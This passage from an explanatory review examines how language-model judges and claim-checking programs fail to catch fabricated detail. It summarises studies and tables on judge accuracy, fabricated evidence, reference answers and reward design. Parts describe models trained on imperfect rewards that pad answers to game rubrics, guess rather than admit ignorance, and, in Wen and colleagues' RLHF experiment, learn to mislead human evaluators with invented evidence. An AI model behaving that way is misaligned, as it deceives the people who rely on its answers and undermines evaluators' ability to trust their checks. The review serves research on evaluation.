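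A location counted as correct if the characters shared by the judge's passage and the real error made up at least half of all the characters in the two combined. For the correction task, the researchers marked the false term and asked for the original. These are the percentages of correct responses from six of the nine models:

| Model | Is there an error? | Which of two answers has it? | Locating a negated sentence | Locating a replaced term | Correcting the term |
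|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 60 | 66 | 47 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 59 | 59 | 7 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71 | 56 | 61 | 46 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65 | 71 | 44 | 46 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67 | 50 | 69 | 13 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 51 | 53 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two columns. The correction scores are somewhat harsh because the wording had to match exactly, so "DNA" would count as wrong if the original was "your DNA".

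Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one. This is surprising because the altered answer differs from the original only where the error is. Six of the nine models were less accurate when comparing, but the other three, including Gemma-3-12B, were more accurate.

### Noticing an error without finding it

Llama-3.3-70B flagged 90% of the altered answers, but only 62% of the answers it flagged had been altered. Given 100 altered and 100 original answers, it would flag about 145 (90 / 0.62), including about 55 originals. It located only 13% of the replaced terms, so it probably reached many of its correct verdicts on altered answers without finding the error.

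Wang and colleagues analysed 5,826 cases in which the seven openly available models pointed to the wrong place for an error. About 61% of the places they chose were unrelated in meaning to the error, and 91% shared no characters with it. The models often chose technical terms, names or general scientific phrases. Accurate surrounding detail may therefore help to hide an error by giving a judge model other things to flag, although nobody tested this by adding or removing detail. Giving Gemma-3-27B worked examples and asking it to reason step by step made it worse at deciding whether an answer contained an error. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered answers it flagged with the share of its flags that were right, fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

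Judge models can also miss a small edit that makes a sound claim unsound. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judge models decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time when the correct verdict changed, and kept it 94.5% of the time when it didn't. They were better at noticing edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more certain, such as changing "may improve" to "consistently improves".

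### When invented evidence supports the claim

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested what happens when a false claim comes with evidence. Their MisBelief dataset has 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, divided equally among three levels of difficulty. The easy claims are plain falsehoods. The medium ones mix accurate context with invented details, much like a fabricated reference. The hard ones stay close to the article but subtly distort it or leave out something important.

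Models rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues then added fabricated evidence, which they had refined over several rounds, and asked again. These are GPT-5's average ratings:

| What GPT-5 saw | Plain falsehood | Accurate context with invented details | Subtle distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Claim and unrefined evidence | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
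| Claim and refined evidence | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Refined evidence with a warning from GPT-4.1 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Refined evidence with a warning from GPT-5 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 3.37 |

Accurate context alone did little to make GPT-5 believe a claim, and unrefined evidence did not help either. With refined evidence, GPT-5 went from disbelieving the medium and hard claims to moderately believing them. When the researchers asked for advice, refined evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting immediately. Qwen-turbo, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, believed the hard claims more when it reasoned (4.05 compared with 3.36).

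A model that cannot look anything up has some reason to believe a claim more when a credible report supports it, so a higher rating is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. Human experts also found the evidence fairly credible, rating it 3.79 out of 5 on average. Because all the claims were false, the experiment measures how much models rely on evidence as a cue, not how well they separate true claims from false ones.

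The warnings in the table come from a defence that Wan and colleagues call Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model reads the evidence and describes how it seems designed to mislead, for example by citing sources selectively. GPT-5 is given this description before the evidence. The warnings lowered its belief at every level, but it stayed higher than it had been without evidence. They worked best when they came from GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence. On average across the models tested, GPT-4.1's warnings lowered belief by 32%, compared with 11% for warnings from Qwen2.5-72B.

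Wan and colleagues argue that intent is easier to recognise than falsehood, because GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. But genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this classification doesn't distinguish the two. The warnings could also lower belief by making models distrust everything, and ruling that out would require a test with true claims and genuine evidence.

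General distrust of this kind does occur. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an unrelated message to the prompt made Gemma-2-27B rate model-written news items 0.19 points less credible on a seven-point scale, but also lowered its ratings of genuine information by 0.30 points. Because the ratings of genuine information fell further, the model became slightly worse at separating the two.

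Kanaan and colleagues used topics based on events after the models' training, which made the models less likely to rely on remembered facts. Three models rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher than model-written items, but rated credible news 2.09 to 2.43 points higher than archived claims that fact-checkers had found false.

Annotators who checked 150 of the model-written items classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and 8 as misleading, and found none verifiably false. A judge that rated these items much lower than genuine information would usually have been wrong, so the small gap is not a failure to detect falsehoods. The archived claims also differed from these items in source and format, so the comparison does not show that model-written falsehoods are harder for models to detect.

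Even a correct verdict may have little effect on what a model does next. In a separate experiment, Kanaan and colleagues gave five models false notices, such as a payment request, then asked the models to act on the notices using simulated tools. The models still acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower for credibility, depending on the model.

### Judging without a reference answer

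*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that nobody could find by reading the answer alone. Someone asked the average cost of building a second storey onto a house. The system retrieved three passages but replied that they contained too little information to give a figure. A judge model given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them listed a price range of $100–300 per square foot.

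If the error is about the world rather than a source, the judge has to compare the answer with what it learned in training. A more capable judge may have learned more facts, but it still can't check a claim against a document it hasn't seen. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on claims paired with source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims not flagged. The judges scored 57–59% without the sources and 78–80% with them.

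Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the dependence on knowledge directly. They had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with reference answers, added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and compared experts' verdicts on models' answers with those of judge models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

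Without a correct reference answer, judge models agreed closely with the experts only on questions the models could answer themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it could not answer, using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A small model with an expert's reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

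Without a reference answer, judge models seem more likely to overrate wrong answers than to underrate right ones. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human ones on a sample that people had also judged. A plausible explanation is that a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can assess only the wording, and fabricated answers usually read well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly found that judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale when they rate a single answer without a reference.

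The average benefit of a reference is often smaller. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references raised the average accuracy of 11 openly available judges from 72.3% to 79.1%, and weaker judges improved the most.

### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Reference answers can contain errors too. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

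In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones to see what judges do when a reference contradicts their own knowledge. In one case, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person. The judge only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, which should be easy because it requires no knowledge of football.

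The table shows accuracy on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same general type:

| Judge | Correct reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with extended reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. More plausible false references caused smaller drops. When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that matched what the judge already believed, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could match answers to a reference, but they overruled references they thought were wrong. They did this less often for facts that change quickly, which they probably know less about.

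A judge that has been told to follow a reference answer fails if it overrules it. If the aim is to find false claims, overruling the reference helps when the reference is wrong and does harm when the judge's own knowledge is wrong or out of date. Judges do not always overrule false references, however. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on questions GPT-4o could answer, a deliberately wrong reference lowered judges' average agreement with experts from 0.46 to 0.21, which suggests that the judges often followed it.

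An incomplete reference can lead a judge to reject a correct answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, in one set of 624 answers, judging by the references alone accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. References can also distract a judge from errors. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the judge relied more than medical experts did on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference, and often missed errors of context.

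### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge model might reject the Loftus and Palmer answer on the mistaken ground that the journal had closed by 1976. If researchers record only whether the judge accepted or rejected the answer, they will count the rejection as a success. The same judge could accept another invented paper if the citation named a different journal.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, therefore scored the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. Each test answer cited an RFC that a later one had replaced, and a judge got credit only if it gave the replacement as the reason for rejecting the answer. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and in some conditions also a line from a record of which RFCs were still in force.

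With a correct record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. They might have been comparing the documents, or they might just have been repeating the record. To find out, Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements, so the record wrongly listed 24 of the old RFCs as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
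|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same documents each time. Gemini could find almost every error from the documents alone, but it missed nearly all of them when the record contradicted the documents. Its perfect score with the correct record was therefore no evidence that it had checked the documents. With the warning, three of the judges again caught most of the errors the contradictory record had made them miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about RFCs that a later document had updated but not replaced.

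In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B rejected almost every citation of an old RFC, even when the question was about a date before the replacement existed. On the replaced RFCs alone, it would have looked like an excellent judge. The stronger judges rarely made this mistake, but they may have relied on titles as a shortcut, because whenever they mistook an update for a replacement, the two documents had nearly identical titles.

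These judges deferred to a false record, but the judges that Lee and colleagues tested often overruled a false reference. The judges' confidence in their own knowledge may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used facts that their judges knew well, while few models are likely to remember the status of every RFC.

### How much newer judges have improved

The ReFACT scores probably understate what current judges can do, because GPT-4o, the strongest commercial model in those results, dates from 2024. GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o with false references. Newer judges are also very good at applying a correct reference, but they still need one.

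Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They wrote 755 questions about a type of solar cell and calculated the answers from 45,441 experimental records. A small model answered each question in six ways, for example from memory or after searching scientific papers, and 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were correct. Three judge models then marked the answers. The last column below is calculated from the published error rates.

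| Judge and what it had | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B, reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B, answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% |

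Without a reference, Qwen3-14B's approval was very weak evidence that an answer was correct, since 25% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 20.4% of all answers. Claude's approval was much stronger evidence, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were still wrong. Retrieved material hardly helped, because at most eight passages from papers cannot confirm a median calculated from hundreds of experiments. The test is demanding because no judge could be expected to remember such figures, and Claude would probably do better on well-known facts.

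Claude had the most trouble with answers that the small model had produced by querying the database of experiments. Without a reference answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 6–11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched papers. These answers could contain real data and still be wrong because the query had calculated a mean instead of the requested median, or had counted the wrong group of materials. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it caught some of these mistakes but still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%.

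## Does training on these judgments make models more convincing than correct?

When a developer trains a model on an evaluator's scores, the evaluator's mistakes can change how the model writes. Suppose raters prefer answers with more detail. A reward model learns this preference, and further training makes detailed answers more probable. Some of the added details concern facts the model never learned, so it invents them. If the next raters can't tell, they prefer those answers too. Researchers have tested some steps of this loop more thoroughly than others:

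| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer fuller answers | Measured for length, with mixed results for names and numbers |
| Reward models learn the preference | Measured, and they sometimes exaggerate it |
| Training on a judge's scores can make answers much longer | Measured |
| The longer answers contain more errors | Measured in a small model |
| People then accept more false answers | Found in one experiment, whose training had serious faults |
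| Invented names, dates and references cause the increase | Inferred |

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, on medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and a judge model rewarded each answer for the share of the list it covered. About 90% of rubric items are met by including something, so saying more could raise an answer's reward a lot but lower it only a little.

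They also tried other rewards. A different model, GPT-5.4, graded the results:

| Reward used in training | Share of the rubric covered | Statements both necessary and correct | Average length in characters | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items on accuracy and brevity | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
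| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage nearly quadrupled the length of the answers, and some of the added material was wrong. The third column combines padding with falsehood, but a separate rating measured factual correctness on a seven-point scale. That rating was 0.76 points lower for coverage training than for the method in the last row, which was about as accurate as the original model.

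However, GPT-5.4 almost always preferred the original model's answers to the longer ones. The training had produced answers that satisfied a checklist, which GPT-5.4 was not given. Rewarding a judge's overall preference avoided most of the damage, probably because the prompt told that judge to consider accuracy and necessity as well as coverage. The loop therefore depends a good deal on what the evaluator is asked to reward.

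OpenAI similarly warns that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric in HealthBench, its test of medical answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the professional version of the test, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

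*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing models that are more convincing and less correct. The researchers used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. It found support for 38.3% of the claims made by QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and 51.4% of those made by its ordinary counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. It may have preferred them for reasons other than how convincing they were, and an unsupported claim is not always false. The researchers suspect that QwQ scored lower because its training rewarded mathematics and coding and neglected factual accuracy, not because raters prefer detail.

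### An experiment with human evaluators

The best-known test of the last steps in the loop used human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models using human ratings or a substitute for them. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

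For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and one on public votes comparing chatbots. For the programs, they approximated human judgment by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. They could consult the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read in that time. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Everyone earned more for correct judgments. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

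| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the share of their answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they hadn't become careless.

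Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but people found it more convincing after training. Before training, it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated, the argument named researchers and gave dollar figures for the economic benefits of open-access journals. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The details seem to have helped persuade the evaluator, but the researchers only read examples of such arguments and did not measure how much the details contributed. Other arguments persuaded people by being more consistent or by hiding a logical error.

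Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. A check with GPT-4o found the shortened text insufficient to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story text. The story model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

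The original study's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other help and that the published paper does not mention the missing text.

They then repeated the training for the version based on public votes. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

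Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three setups without human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were more convincing than before. If they were as convincing as the errors after training in the original experiment, people would accept 70% of the 28% of answers that were wrong, or about 20% of all answers. In the original experiment, this figure was about 22% before training (47% of 48%) and about 35% afterwards (70% of 50%). Training could therefore make each wrong answer more convincing and still lead people to accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, if it also makes the model right more often.

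Given this criticism, the size of the original effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. But the criticism applies less to questions that neither the model nor the evaluator can answer. When someone asks for an obscure reference, the model may not have learned of one and the reward model can't look it up, so training can only reward how the reference looks. The experiment on stories accidentally created much the same conditions.

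### When guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Training can favour a specific guess even if it fools nobody. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 20% chance of naming the right year can expect

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

from a guess and nothing from admitting ignorance. Under this rule, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice, and training towards a higher score will make guesses more frequent.

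Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests used to compare models reward guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that always guesses. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the rest are right 20% of the time, the first model scores 60, while the second scores 68 but gives 32 false answers. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because adding a few tests for false answers would not outweigh the reward for guessing on all the others.

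If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a 20% guess | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | 90% |

A developer can also give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but if the credit is small, guessing is often still the better choice. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering scores higher on average than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%, so a model with a 20% chance of being right should still guess. An answer also has to match the reference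 exactly. If the reference was 2001, "the early 2000s" would score 0, and the model would do better with a precise guess.

The choice of penalty can change which model comes out ahead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Declining costs nothing. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores:

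| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Gemini wins this test, which penalizes wrong answers. Claude would win if only correct answers counted, but Gemini moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. It is about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the rate excludes correct answers, Claude's 69% corresponds to wrong answers on about 22% of all questions.

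The best net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored just above zero. The top score is now 54, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. But a model can have high accuracy and still guess often. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly.

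### Training for accuracy without losing the answer

Longer answers are harder to score because they contain many claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. One option is to reward precision, the share of claims that evidence supports. But a model can raise its precision by saying less, since an answer with only one claim scores 100% if that claim is supported.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this early in training. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, and trained it to imitate the most precise of its own answers. Its average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

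They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that had up to three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that are supported. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

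An early experiment showed why relevance matters. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision and detail.

A model can also improve its score by surrounding a false central claim with accurate detail, because precision counts the central claim as one claim among many. In the invented Loftus and Palmer reference, four of the six statements are true, so the first term is 4/7, or 0.57. Adding four true statements about eyewitness memory would raise it to 8/11, or 0.73, although the paper still would not exist. Removing the two false statements instead would raise it to 4/5, or 0.80, but the answer would no longer name a study.

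The final results of the different rewards, averaged over six tests, were:

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
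| All three, small weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

In this stage, rewarding precision alone made answers less relevant without reducing the number of facts in them, and adding a reward for detail made them even less relevant. Rewarding precision and relevance together gave the best compromise, with about half as many unsupported claims as the original model and 23% more supported ones. Still, nearly a third of the claims lacked support. No people checked the answers, and versions of VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final measurements, so some of the improvement may only reflect what VeriScore accepts.

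Ryu and colleagues dealt with the same trade-off by requiring each statement to be necessary as well as correct. If several sentences cover the same item in the rubric, they share the credit for it, so repetition earns less. The reward then combines precision P with rubric coverage R:

2PR / (P + R)

This formula gives only 32% to an answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision, though the simple average is 50%. It gives 50% to an answer with 50% for both. A model therefore can't make up for very low precision by covering more of the rubric. When the researchers used the simple average instead, the model gained 2.1 points of precision and lost 6.3 points of coverage.

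Some training rewards include other safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a length penalty and a reward model trained on preferences. The preference model is meant to keep answers readable, but it could also favor long answers and partly offset the length penalty. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes, as a comparison, an all-or-nothing reward based on checking the answer against retrieved documents. If one error forfeits the whole reward, adding true details around it no longer helps. But each extra claim is another chance to make an error, so this kind of reward could also encourage very short answers.

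### How often current models make false claims

A low error rate per claim can coexist with a high error rate per answer. If each claim has probability e of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per claim, about 40% of answers with 50 claims would contain an error. OpenAI has published both rates for several models. Aigazine, a news site, reported these from the system card for GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025:

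| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If GPT-5.2's answers averaged 20 claims and errors were independent, about 15% of answers would contain at least one error. The figure in the last column is lower, perhaps because errors cluster in a few answers or because many wrong claims were too minor to count there.

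OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The system card again measures errors both per claim and per answer, using a grading model with web access. OpenAI chose these prompts because they were likely to cause errors, so the results do not show how often ordinary ChatGPT answers are wrong.

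The system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports errors per answer on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. This comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because some of the flagged conversations may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol. A different model with the same overall error rate would probably do better than Sol on cases where Sol had already failed.

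*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports an overall 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement does not make clear whether these are percentages of claims or of answers. The drop is large by either measure, but 4.2% of answers would be a much better result than 4.2% of claims. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who pointed out that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

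Neither rate separates an error in the central claim from an error in the surrounding detail. A wrong page number and an invented paper can each count as one false claim in one answer. A few tests consider how much an error matters. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication, even if the work meets every other requirement.

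## Which checks stop detail from passing for truth?

Judging statements only by how detailed they were helped people catch liars in interviews, but it can't expose an invented reference that is as detailed as a real one. A better check compares the answer with something outside it, or at least keeps the evaluator from giving credit for detail alone. The best-developed method for long answers is claim-level checking, which splits an answer into single statements and checks each against evidence.

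### Checking one claim at a time

Programs for claim-level checking differ, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Pick out the sentences that state checkable facts, leaving out opinions and instructions.
2. Split them into single statements.
3. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone. "They published it in 1976" becomes "Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published 'Background Noise and the Fading of Eyewitness Memory' in 1976".
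4. Search the web or a collection of documents for evidence about each statement.
5. Label each statement as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.
6. Divide the number of supported statements by the total. The result is the answer's precision.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that rewrites a sentence before splitting it into claims, and stops if the sentence can't stand alone. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), a program that treats examples and hypothetical cases as claims would penalise an answer for text that nobody could verify.

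Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with FActScore. In 2024, SAFE added web search and a measure of how many facts an answer supplies. VeriScore then limited the check to verifiable statements.

Splitting can introduce its own errors. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that cut sentences too finely or change their meaning. Cutting too finely could completely hide the error in a false reference. Suppose a reference credits real researchers with somebody else's paper. The paper exists and the people are researchers, so the only false claim is that these people wrote this paper. A program that separates the names from the title will never check that claim.

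ElementCheck, a program built by Wang and colleagues, therefore keeps each sentence whole and maps the links between its names and facts. It checks a simple sentence all at once and a complicated one link by link. If it finds too little evidence for some links, it writes a narrower claim about them and searches again.

The researchers compared it with earlier programs on sentences that people had already checked. The ranges below cover five underlying models, except SAFE, which they ran only with GPT-4o mini. The costs are also for GPT-4o mini, on answers averaging 465 words.

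| Program | Balanced accuracy | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 53.5% | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 58.3–64.5% | 45 | 34 |
| FastFact | 56.6–62.6% | 23 | 5 |
| ElementCheck | 64.8–70.4% | 26 | 21 |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best of these programs is a weak check on a single sentence. (FastFact needs few searches because it relies more on what the model remembers.)

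The main weakness is in catching unsupported sentences. With one search per sentence, a version of ElementCheck using GPT-4o mini accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but flagged only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. Doubling the number of search results lowered the share of unsupported sentences flagged to 10.9%. Searching again for the unresolved parts raised that share to 52.0%, but acceptance of supported sentences fell to 88.9%. With GPT-5.1, the full program flagged 79.8% of the unsupported sentences but also rejected a third of the supported ones.

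### When eight statements out of nine are true

Even a perfect claim-level checker would have a blind spot, because precision counts every statement equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, illustrate this with the question of how many planets the solar system has. Suppose an answer says there are nine, then correctly names Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune as planets. That makes nine statements, of which eight are true:

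precision = 8/9 ≈ 89%

The only false statement is the central claim. An answer that correctly says "eight" but lists the Moon in place of Venus also scores 89%, though it is much more useful to the person who asked.

To measure the problem, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, changing as little else as possible. They also had it label each statement as vital, okay or less important for the question, without considering whether it was true. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

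| Measure | Original answers | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share of all statements | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Supported share of vital statements | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital statement | 45.0% | 89.5% |

Ordinary precision fell by only 6 points when the answer to the question became wrong. When the researchers had GPT-4o delete the key information instead, precision didn't fall at all.

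Flagging any answer with an unsupported vital statement catches about 90% of the falsified answers but also flags 45% of the originals, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Some of those originals may have been wrong, so the flag could be more useful than this ratio suggests. It works less well for requests such as a biography, where many statements count as vital. There it flags 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals. The labels require one extra model call per answer.

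A less drastic approach is to give important statements more weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) defines weighted precision as

weighted precision = total weight of true statements / total weight of all statements

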